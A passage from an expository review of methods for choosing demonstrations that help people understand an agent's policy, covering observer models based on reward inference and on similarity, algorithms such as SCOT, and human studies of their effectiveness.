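| Other car, wide gap | 3 and 0 | 1 and 4 | *w* below 2 |
| Other car, narrow gap | 7 and 0 | 1 and 4 | *w* below 0.67 |

In the empty lane, the car merges at once whatever *w* is, so the viewer learns nothing from any number of such examples, and the probability they give the true value stays at 25%. When there is another car and a wide gap, the agent's car merges in front of it, which rules out *w* = 3 and *w* = 6 and raises the probability to 50%. When the gap is narrow, the agent's car slows down and merges behind, which rules out *w* = 0.5 and leaves only the true value.

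### Viewers who judge by eye

Real viewers can't work out the best path for every set of weights. The 2017 paper therefore allows for approximate inference, in which the effect of an example depends on the distance *d* between the path shown and the best path for the candidate weights. With a "deterministic" effect, the viewer keeps a candidate if *d* is at most a threshold τ and drops it otherwise. With a "probabilistic" effect, the viewer never drops a candidate, but multiplies its probability by

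exp(−λd)

where λ sets how sharply the viewer penalises a mismatch.

There are three ways to measure the distance. The reward distance is how much reward, under the candidate's weights, the car would have lost by driving the path shown. The Euclidean distance is the average distance between the car's states on the two paths at the same moments, so it describes a viewer who can't distinguish paths that look alike. The strategy distance is zero if both paths follow the same broad plan, such as merging in front, and infinite otherwise. Because the strategy distance takes only these two values, the deterministic and probabilistic effects give the same result for it, which leaves five approximate models instead of six.

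In the wide-gap example, a car with *w* = 3 would incur a penalty of 9 for merging in front and 7 for merging behind, so the reward distance is 2. For *w* = 6, the distance is 8. A deterministic viewer with τ = 3 rules out only *w* = 6. A probabilistic viewer with λ = 0.5 multiplies the weights of *w* = 3 and *w* = 6 by 0.37 and 0.02, respectively, and gives the true value a probability of 42%. After both the wide-gap and narrow-gap examples, the true value has a probability of 33% for the deterministic viewer and 50% for the probabilistic viewer, compared with 100% under exact inference. Both viewers would benefit from further examples that would be redundant for an exact learner.

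### Choosing examples one at a time

The method repeatedly adds the example that most raises the probability of θ*, stopping after ten examples or when no other example helps. This greedy approach can fail because two examples may be useful only in combination. But if effects are deterministic and the viewer starts with all candidates equally likely, an example eliminates the same candidates whenever it appears, so showing it later can't eliminate more of the remaining candidates than showing it earlier. This makes the number eliminated a submodular function of the examples shown. By a standard result, *n* greedy choices then eliminate at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the number of candidates that the best *n* examples would.

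The guarantee applies to the number of candidates eliminated, not to the viewer's final belief. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates and the best ten examples would leave only the true one. Ten greedily chosen examples could still leave about 370, and a viewer who considered these equally likely would give each a probability of about 0.3%. In practice, greedy selection usually does much better than this worst case.

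### The driving study

The researchers generated 21,216 highway situations, each with one other car. In most of them, the two cars never had to interact, as in an empty lane. The rest involved merging, a car ahead or a tailgater. In each of these three types, the self-driving car could follow one of two strategies. The reward had five features, including distance to the other car, turning and changes in speed.

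They recruited 191 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of the 161 who passed an attention check. Each person saw examples chosen by exact inference or by one of the five approximate models. For each of six new situations, participants then picked the car's path from four options and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The score for each answer was its confidence rating, made negative if the answer was wrong.

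The deterministic model with Euclidean distance performed best, significantly outperforming exact inference (p = 0.025). Most of the other approximate models did little better than exact inference. The researchers identified the best of the five after seeing the results, so the p-value somewhat overstates the evidence. But Euclidean distance had already been the most robust choice in simulations where the viewer learned differently from how the model assumed.

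Exact inference chose only one example, because in that situation every other set of candidate weights would have produced a different path, even if only slightly. A person is unlikely to notice such small differences. The better model showed more examples, but this alone doesn't seem to explain its advantage, since the number of examples was uncorrelated with performance across conditions (r = 0.03).

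The researchers chose τ and λ from a range of powers of ten instead of estimating them from people's behaviour. They picked the values that made the method select the most examples while still noticeably raising the probability of the true weights. The study therefore tests a plausible guess about how people approximate, and a better-fitted model might do better.

Another 28 people saw eight randomly chosen situations, and the best approximate model didn't significantly outperform this random selection (p = 0.23). One possible reason is that some people seemed to assume the car always did what they had seen. Those who had seen the car merge in front, but never behind, did worse on merge-behind questions than people who had seen no merging at all.

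The researchers then had the method add an example of every missing strategy once further examples stopped raising the probability of the true weights by much. With this coverage rule, the best approximate model significantly outperformed the random examples (p = 0.049). Random examples with the same coverage did not (p = 0.159). This suggests that the observer model and the coverage rule both contribute, but the evidence is thin. The two new groups had only 53 people between them, and 0.049 wouldn't survive a correction for the number of comparisons. (For coverage on its own, the paper gives p = 0.07 with an F-statistic of 1.82, which would correspond to about 0.18. The p-value fits if 1.82 is really a t-statistic.)

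### The fewest demonstrations

Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the smallest set of demonstrations that would teach an exact learner the agent's policy. They start from the policy's behavioural equivalence class, the set of all reward weights for which the policy is optimal:

BEC(π) = {θ : π is optimal for the reward θ·φ}

To find it, let μ(s, a) be the list of discounted feature totals to expect after taking action *a* in state *s* and then following the policy. Multiplying each total by its weight and adding up gives the action value, so θ·μ(s, a) = Q(s, a). The policy is optimal if, in every state, the action *a* that it takes is at least as good as every alternative *b*:

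θ·μ(s, a) − θ·μ(s, b) ≥ 0

Each of these conditions rules out half of the space of possible weights, and the class is the set of weights that satisfy every condition. A single demonstration provides only the conditions for the states it passes through, so it usually leaves more weights possible than the whole policy does.

The left side of the condition is an action gap, but a viewer of this kind learns only its sign. This turns the logic of importance scores around. Lee and colleagues use a delivery robot that loses 3 points for entering mud and 1 for each step. Ignoring discounting, three scenes with a single patch of mud would teach the following:

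| Extra steps to avoid the mud | What the robot does | Gap between the two routes | What the viewer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Avoids it | 3 | Mud costs at least 0 steps |
| 2 | Avoids it | 1 | Mud costs at least 2 steps |
| 4 | Drives through | 1 | Mud costs at most 4 steps |

A summary ranked by the gap would begin with the first scene, from which an observer learns the least. In the other two, a slightly different reward would have changed the robot's choice, and an observer who sees both can infer that the penalty for mud is between 2 and 4 steps.

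Brown and Niekum's algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), works as follows:

1. Compute the best policy for the true reward, and its feature totals.
2. List all the conditions that define the policy's equivalence class.
3. Remove those that follow from the others.
4. Generate demonstrations from every possible starting state, and note which of the remaining conditions each one establishes.
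5. Add the demonstration that establishes the most conditions not yet covered, and repeat until none is left.

In a six-cell grid with one grey cell, an observer could not tell from a demonstration that began at one starting point whether grey cells had a lower reward than white ones. The observer could learn as much from a demonstration that began in the top right corner, where the robot had to go around the grey cell, as from the full policy.

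In 20 random grids with eight features, SCOT used 17 state-action pairs on average and took about a second. A program that learned from these pairs chose a wrong action in 0.7% of states. An earlier method, which keeps choosing demonstrations to shrink the volume of possible weights, stopped after about eight pairs and took nearly three hours with its most thorough settings. A program that learned from the earlier method's pairs chose a wrong action in 19% of states.

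SCOT doesn't always find the minimum, because step 5 is greedy. Brown and Niekum give its guarantee as 1 − 1/e, but that figure usually describes how much a fixed number of greedy choices can cover. SCOT's choices must cover everything, and the usual guarantee in that case is that a greedy method needs at most about ln *m* + 1 times the minimum number of choices, where *m* is the number of conditions.

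They also describe a learner that takes into account that a teacher chose the examples. It favours reward functions that the demonstrations would have been good choices for teaching, and in a ball-sorting task it learned from fewer demonstrations than a standard learner. Similar reasoning might explain the driving study, where people who saw only merges in front may have assumed that a sensible teacher would have shown them any exception.

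### From ideal learners to people

In 2021, Lee and colleagues tested SCOT's demonstrations on 54 participants, who learned three grid games, including the one with mud, and then had to give the best route in new layouts. Participants knew which features affected the reward but not how each was weighted. Those who saw SCOT's demonstrations gave the best route 61% of the time. Others saw the same number of demonstrations, chosen to rule out fewer reward weights, and were right 65% or 67% of the time. The differences weren't significant, but participants rated SCOT's demonstrations as less informative.

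In theory, SCOT's two or three demonstrations contained everything there was to learn. Lee and colleagues suspect that people couldn't absorb so much from so few examples and would have benefited from repetition. In a second study with 108 people, showing five demonstrations from easy to hard worked no better than showing them in reverse. Removing irrelevant clutter and changing little from one scene to the next raised success on the hardest questions from 31% to 45%. An observer model based only on reward weights can't explain this, because the extra mud in a cluttered scene doesn't affect the robot's route.

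SCOT also has a problem with the alternatives it assumes a viewer compares with the robot's route. It generates them by changing one action and then having the robot follow its usual policy. In the mud game, this can produce a route that avoids the mud at first and goes through it later, which no consistent preference would explain. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead draw several sets of weights from what the viewer probably believes so far. They compute the best route for each set and choose the demonstration that rules out the most possibilities. For example, a viewer who has just seen the robot go around some mud may expect it to do so even when the detour is long, so the next demonstration shows it driving through the mud in that case.

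In a study with 216 people, those who saw the new demonstrations answered 44% of hard questions correctly, compared with 37% for the older method, but 83% of easy questions, compared with 90%. The overall difference was not significant, and people found the new demonstrations more mentally demanding. The researchers suggest that the first few demonstrations may have contradicted viewers' expectations too strongly.

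The same study provides good evidence for a measure of how hard a question will be. The measure is how many of the weights that a viewer still considers possible would lead to the right answer. People got 86% of the questions right when many of those weights did, and 40% when few did. The measure could help in choosing fair test questions for any kind of summary.

### Correcting the observer model

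All these methods assume that viewers learn what the model predicts. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) checks this by testing viewers during teaching. It models the viewer with a particle filter, a large collection of possible reward weights, each with its own probability. A demonstration lowers the probability of weights that conflict with it, and stronger conflicts lower it more. When the viewer gives a wrong answer, the filter shifts towards weights that would explain the mistake, and the next demonstration addresses that mistake.

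One study compared three groups of 68 people. One group watched demonstrations chosen in advance, one also received test questions with corrections, and one received further demonstrations and questions after each mistake. The typical number of demonstrations and questions was the same in each group. Participants were scored on regret, which is how much less reward their predicted route earned than the robot's. Regret averaged 0.42 in the first group and 0.24 in the third, which was 43% lower (p = 0.027). The second group averaged 0.29, which wasn't significantly different from either.

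Most of the benefit came from the harder of two games. The groups differed in their predictions but not in their ratings of how well they understood the robot. The study doesn't show how much the particle filter contributed, because no group received remedial teaching without it. Answering questions may itself help people learn. A fixed highlight video can't adapt to its viewer, but it could easily include a few pauses for the viewer to guess the agent's next move.

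### A score for surprise

Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein turn the viewer's beliefs into a score for individual actions. Their proposal appears in *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), a collection of workshop papers. They assume that the viewer expects better actions to be more likely, in the same proportions as under a maximum-entropy policy. Let P(a | s, R) be the probability that the viewer would give to action *a* in state *s* if the agent's reward function were R. If R₁ to Rₘ are reward functions drawn from the viewer's current belief, and R* is the true one, the score is

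score(s, a) = P(a | s, R*) / [(1/m) Σ P(a | s, Rᵢ)]

An action scores high if it is likely under the true reward but the viewer doesn't expect it. Suppose the delivery robot takes the better route at the fork with probability 0.9. If half of the viewer's candidate rewards also give that route a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1, the viewer expects it with probability 0.5, and it scores 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. On the bridge, the only safe action scores 1 despite the large action gap, because a viewer who understands the danger already expects it and would learn nothing from the clip.

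The method then searches for the action sequence with the highest discounted total score. If applied as written, the ratio could make the method demonstrate behaviour that the robot rarely shows. For example, an action with a true probability of 0.01 scores 10 if the viewer expects it with probability 0.001, which is higher than the 1.8 at the fork. Restricting the demonstrations to the robot's likely actions would prevent this.

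Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the method in a small grid with three goals of different value. A simulated viewer's beliefs about all three goals came closer to the truth after the chosen demonstrations than after ordinary expert demonstrations. The researchers have not yet tested the method on people or compared it with existing machine-teaching methods.

### Known features and optimal agents

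Some evidence suggests that people infer rewards. Lee and colleagues had two coders classify 47 comments from their 2021 studies. One coder judged that 25 described weighing rewards, and the other judged that 27 did. Far fewer described copying the demonstrations, which is how imitation-based observer models assume people learn. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, asked people to explain their predictions about similar games. Of the 25 who did, 15 reasoned mostly about rewards and trade-offs, and they tended to predict better than the others.

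But these numbers are small, and the instructions may have encouraged this reasoning, because Lee and colleagues told participants which features affected the reward and that the features had different weights. Someone watching a real robot isn't told this. If the delivery robot avoids wet floors and the manager doesn't know that wetness matters, the manager may think its detours are random or attribute them to something irrelevant, such as the colour of the walls.

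*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) calls this a worldview mismatch. It defines a "teaching risk", which measures how bad a policy can be for the teacher while still looking optimal to the learner. If the risk is small, a learner that matches the teacher's feature totals is guaranteed a nearly optimal policy. The paper proposes teaching the most useful missing features first and then giving demonstrations. A highlight summary could teach a missing feature with a simple caption, such as one saying that the robot can detect wet floors.

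The agent must also behave optimally for some reward built from those features. Under exact inference, one mistake is enough to mislead the viewer permanently. If the car in the merging example had accidentally slowed down in front of a wide gap, the viewer would have ruled out 0.5 and 1, and no later example could have restored the true value. Approximate inference tolerates mistakes better, and the particle filter restarts when new evidence conflicts too strongly with its current estimates. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that real demonstrations are noisy and features always miss something, so such conflicts should be expected outside the laboratory.

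The studies with people avoided this problem by showing behaviour that was optimal for a known reward. A trained neural network may have a known reward function and still behave suboptimally. For example, the clumsy robot that keeps falling down the stairs loses as much reward from a fall as a nimble one does, so a manager who correctly inferred this penalty would wrongly predict that the robot stays upright.

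## Observers who generalise from similar states

A manager who has watched the clumsy robot fall down one flight of stairs can predict that it will fall down a similar flight, without knowing anything about its rewards. Lage and colleagues built an observer model on this idea. Their viewer expects the agent to do what it did in similar states in the summary, without inferring the agent's rewards. Machine-learning researchers call this imitation learning.

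### Spreading actions over a graph

The model needs a rule for combining examples that resemble a new state to different degrees. Lage and colleagues use the Gaussian random field, which Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, developed for classifying data when only a few items have labels. Every state is a node in a graph, and the link between two states has a weight *w* that is larger the more alike they are. If the states have features x and y, one possible weight is

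w = exp(−Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² / σᵢ²)

where the length scale σ sets how close two states must be to count as alike.

The model takes one action at a time. It sets f(s) to 1 if the summary shows the agent taking that action in state s, and to 0 if the summary shows a different action. For the unseen states, it picks the values of f that minimise

½ Σ w(s, t) [f(s) − f(t)]²

which gives similar states similar values. Setting the derivative for each unseen state to zero gives

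f(s) = Σ w(s, t) f(t) / Σ w(s, t)

so each unseen state gets the weighted average of its neighbours, many of which are unseen too. One can also read f(s) as a probability. Start at s and keep moving to a neighbour at random, favouring heavier links, until you reach a state from the summary. Then f(s) is the chance that the agent takes the action in question there. The observer predicts the action if f(s) exceeds 0.5. (With three or more actions, it can happen that none of them does, and Lage and colleagues don't explain what the observer predicts then.)

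Labels can spread to distant states through unseen ones. Zhu and colleagues tried the method on 186 points arranged in two spirals, with only two points labelled, and the labels followed the spirals. This is useful for classifying data but doubtful as a model of a person, who can't generalise from one state to another through states they have never seen.

### Choosing examples for this observer

The summary starts empty. At each step, the algorithm tries adding each remaining state-action pair, recomputes the observer's predictions, and keeps the pair that leaves the fewest mistakes on unseen states.

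Suppose the delivery robot comes to five crossings with 0, 1, 3, 4 and 7 people in the way. It goes ahead at the first three and waits at the last two. To keep the sums simple, we link only neighbouring crossings in this list, with a weight of 1 divided by the difference in the number of people. The value of f for waiting then changes linearly between two examples.

With only one example, the observer predicts the same action everywhere. An example of going ahead leaves two mistakes and an example of waiting leaves three, so the algorithm starts with one of the three crossings where the robot goes. Say it picks the empty one. The table gives f for waiting after each possible second example:

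| Second example | 1 person | 3 people | 4 people | 7 people | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person: goes | shown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 people: goes | 0 | shown | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 people: waits | 0.25 | 0.75 | shown | 1 | 1 |
| 7 people: waits | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.57 | shown | 0 |

The algorithm picks the crossing with seven people, which puts the observer's dividing line at 3.5 people, where the robot's behaviour changes. If it had started from the crossing with three people, it would pick the one with four next, and the observer would again make no mistakes. If it had started from the crossing with one person, no second example would remove every mistake. The three starting points tie at the first step, so whether two examples are enough depends on how the tie happens to be broken.

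(The formula that Lage and colleagues print for this step minimises the number of correct predictions. Followed literally, it would start with a crossing where the robot waits. Their text describes minimising errors, so this is presumably a misprint.)

None of this uses the action values, so a wrong prediction at a crossing where a collision is likely counts the same as a wrong prediction at one where waiting only wastes a second.

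### Evidence for each kind of observer

Psychologists have good evidence that people infer goals, at least in simple scenes. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed people animations of an agent moving through a maze towards one of several objects. Their model infers the agent's goal by assuming that it takes roughly the most efficient route there. The model predicted people's judgements well in three experiments, including one in which people predicted the agent's future actions from its past ones. The paper also cites research in which infants aged six to twelve months expected an agent to keep using the most efficient means to its goal even after the surroundings changed. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* later reviewed such work and reports that models of this type can closely match how observers infer other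 people's preferences, beliefs and even habits.

The case for the similarity observer is more indirect. Lage and colleagues cite the exemplar theory of classification, which holds that people categorise a new object by comparing it with objects they remember. They also cite evidence that people sometimes make their own choices by relying on what worked before instead of planning ahead. They suggest that people may treat the choices of others in the same way, but this is a guess. Baker and colleagues draw the same distinction between relying on past success and planning ahead, but propose instead that people understand others by running their own planning system in reverse.

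*A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation* provides more direct support. It reports two brain-imaging studies of people learning by observation and investigates how the brain chooses between repeating another person's past choices and inferring their goals. If the brain does choose between these strategies, a viewer of highlights may use either one, depending on the situation.

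### What a mismatch costs in simulation

Lage and colleagues made summaries for each kind of observer and tested each observer on both kinds of summary. The goal-inferring observer used inverse reinforcement learning, and its summaries came from a version of SCOT modified to stop at a fixed number of states. If SCOT finished early, they filled the remaining space with random trajectories.

They used three environments. The first was a 9-by-9 gridworld whose tiles came in five colours, worth 100, 10, 0, −10 and −100. The second was a small Pac-Man board with one ghost and one pellet walled in on three sides. The third was an HIV treatment simulator in which the agent saw six measurements of a patient's condition and decided whether to give each of two drugs. Summaries had 24 states in the gridworld and the HIV simulator, and 12 in Pac-Man. The researchers measured how often the observer correctly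 predicted the agent's action in unseen states, and how much the return would differ if the observer's predicted policy replaced the agent's.

With matched summaries, the similarity observer predicted actions better in Pac-Man and the HIV simulator, while the goal-inferring observer did better in the gridworld. The similarity observer's gridworld features included the colours of neighbouring tiles but nothing further away, so it could not tell a valuable tile three steps to the left from one three steps to the right.

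Mismatched summaries nearly always did much worse. The paper shows the full results only as shades of colour, but it gives numbers for the four summaries that the researchers later showed to people:

| Summary | Similarity observer, all unseen states | Goal-inferring observer, all unseen states | Similarity observer, nine test states | Goal-inferring observer, nine test states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
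| HIV, made for similarity | 89% | 44% | 67% | 33% |
| HIV, made for goals | 76% | 91% | 33% | 78% |
| Gridworld, made for similarity | 63% | 20% | 78% | 22% |
| Gridworld, made for goals | 24% | 91% | 11% | 100% |

Guessing would give 25% accuracy in the HIV simulator and 20% in the gridworld. A goal-inferring observer who saw the wrong gridworld summary was therefore no better than chance, even after seeing the agent's action on 24 of the 81 tiles. The wrong summary would probably reduce accuracy less in typical cases, because the researchers chose summaries that showed the effect.

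There were two exceptions. In Pac-Man, the goal-inferring observer did about equally well with either kind of summary. In the HIV simulator, the similarity observer predicted few actions correctly from a goal-based summary with four-step trajectories, but the value loss was small. Presumably many of the wrongly predicted treatments worked nearly as well as the correct ones, as with wrong actions in the delivery robot's corridor.

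### The study with 147 people

The human study used the gridworld and the HIV simulator. Lage and colleagues recruited 147 people on Mechanical Turk and showed each of them one of the four summaries in the table. Everyone answered three practice questions, predicted the agent's action in the nine test states, and then explained in writing how they had decided. The summary stayed on the screen throughout, so the task didn't test memory.

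In the HIV simulator, patients appeared as bar charts with the treatment written above, and the names of the disease, drugs and measurements were disguised. Participants were right 45% of the time with the similarity-based summary and 33% with the goal-based one (p < 0.001), or about one more correct answer out of nine. Judging by their explanations, 78% of participants had matched charts to similar charts, and only one had reasoned about what the treatments were for.

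This is the study's main evidence that matching the summary to the viewer helps people, but the benefit may be considerably smaller on typical states. With the wrong summary, the similarity observer's accuracy fell from 67% to 33% on the nine test states, but only from 89% to 76% over all unseen states. The questions therefore came from states where the choice of summary mattered more than usual.

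The summaries also differed in form, with 12 separate states in the similarity-based one and four runs of three consecutive states in the goal-based one. Consecutive states of a patient are probably much alike, so the similarity-based summary may have helped simply by showing more variety. A third group shown 12 varied states chosen without an observer model would have tested this.

In the gridworld, the type of summary people saw made no difference (38% against 37%, p = 0.24). About 27% of participants described reasoning about goals and 15% described copying actions from similar tiles. The rest gave descriptions too vague to classify. The goal reasoners got 66% right and the copiers 27%, but the type of summary made no difference even among the goal reasoners.

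That last result is hard to reconcile with the simulations, where the goal-inferring observer scored 22% on the same questions with the similarity-based summary. The written answers suggest an explanation. Many people noticed that the agent stopped on blue tiles and assumed that it always took the shortest path to the nearest one. Either summary was enough to give them this idea. The simulated observer had to infer a reward for every colour, without assuming that a single colour would explain most of the behaviour. In *Toward Robust Summarization of Agent Policies*, a talk on the study, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues ask whether assuming that few features matter would model people better.

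People also used features that neither model had. Some gridworld participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that only tile colours mattered. In the HIV simulator, some compared the heights of the bars and others the overall shape of the chart. A summary based on similarity therefore needs both the right kind of observer and a measure of similarity that matches the viewer's.

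### When nobody knows how the viewer thinks

Lage and colleagues suspect that people copy the agent's actions from similar states in unfamiliar domains and infer its goals in familiar ones. The results fit this explanation, but the agent's goal was also harder to work out in the HIV domain, where one participant complained of not knowing whether high bars were good or bad.

The same person may change methods partway through. One gridworld participant described copying the example board the first time and ranking the colours the second time. The summary may also influence which method people use. Of the 20 goal reasoners, 12 had seen the goal-based summary, which drew each run as a continuous coloured path, and 8 had seen the other summary. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

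When the type of observer is unknown, one option is to choose the summary with the higher worst-case accuracy. In the HIV results for all unseen states, this is the goal-based summary, which gives at least 76% accuracy with either observer, while the similarity-based summary can give as little as 44%. The similarity-based summary has the higher expected accuracy only if the chance that the observer generalises from similar states is above about 78%. In the gridworld, neither summary is safe, because accuracy is 24% or less when the observer doesn't match the summary.

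Some summaries are more robust than others when the observer generalises differently than assumed. In earlier simulations, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, found that goal-based summaries made of two-step trajectories helped the similarity observer more than four-step ones in both Pac-Man and the HIV simulator, possibly because shorter trajectories cover more separate situations with the same number of states. In the gridworld, no summary held up under a mismatch, even with 48 states.

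A summary of the crossings can suit both observers. Examples with zero and seven people lead the similarity observer to the right answers, but a goal-inferring observer learns only that the robot's limit lies between them. Examples with three and four people also lead the similarity observer to the right answers, and they show the goal-inferring observer exactly where the limit is. An algorithm could look for such sets by maximising either the average of the two observers' accuracies or the lower of the two. Nobody seems to have tested this with people.

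### Adapting to the person

In their talk, Lage and colleagues say that ideally, the viewer would say after each example what they believe the policy is, and the next example would correct that belief. They use an observer model instead because questioning people at every step is hard.

Recent work partly addresses this. Lee and colleagues' closed-loop teaching uses test answers to track the viewer's beliefs, and Choudhury and colleagues' surprise score depends on the beliefs of a simulated viewer. In the 2025 workshop collection edited by Alon and colleagues, Choudhury and colleagues also discuss a personalised method by Qian and Unhelkar (2022), which maintains a probability for each candidate policy the viewer might have in mind. This method doesn't require the viewer to think in terms of rewards, but the agent's true policy has to be among the candidates, and the computation grows in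 proportion to their number.

In the same collection, Moorman, Zhao and colleagues propose using conversation instead. When a person does something the robot didn't expect, the robot asks why. A language model then works out which fact is missing and whether the person or the robot lacks it. The robot corrects its own model or explains the fact to the person, who repeats it back. They outlined a study in which a person and a robot prepare a dinner party together, but had not yet run it.

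Apart from Qian and Unhelkar's method, these systems mostly adapt to what the viewer believes and assume a particular way of generalising. This could backfire with a viewer who copies actions from similar states. Lee and colleagues' particle filter would attribute such a viewer's wrong answers to mistaken reward weights and choose the next demonstration to correct a belief the viewer never had.

A short quiz could help tell the two kinds of observer apart by using states where the observer models predict different answers. The three practice questions in Lage and colleagues' study could have used such states. Suppose a similarity observer would give a certain answer 45% of the time and a goal-inferring observer 30% of the time. If the viewer gives that kind of answer to all three questions, the odds that they are a similarity observer rise by a factor of 1.5³, or about 3.4, which raises the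 probability from 50% to 77%. Six such answers would raise it to 92%. No study seems to have sorted viewers this way and then given each group a different summary.

### Observer models against importance scores

No study seems to have compared summaries chosen by an observer model with importance-based highlights on the same task. Lage and colleagues compared their two observer models only with each other, and left combining them with important states to future work. Choudhury and colleagues criticise scores based on action gaps and entropy for ignoring what the viewer already believes, but haven't tested their method against these scores. The closest evidence from people comes from the self-driving study by Menkes and colleagues. Summaries from which a trained model, in effect an imitation-learning observer, could predict the car's actions also helped people judge when to take over.

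The result of a direct comparison between the two selection methods would probably depend on which places the questions cover. Suppose the delivery robot always takes the same action in a given place but different actions in different places, and a viewer predicts correctly only in places they have seen. If a summary can show two places, an algorithm that minimises mistakes over all 1,000 visits would choose the corridor and the stairwell, and the viewer would be right 85% of the time. Selecting by the best-minus-worst gap would give the stairwell and the bridge, and the viewer would be right 29% of the time. But if the questions covered only the stairwell and the bridge, where a wrong action does the most harm, the viewer of the second summary would answer them all correctly, while the viewer of the first would answer only those about the stairwell correctly.
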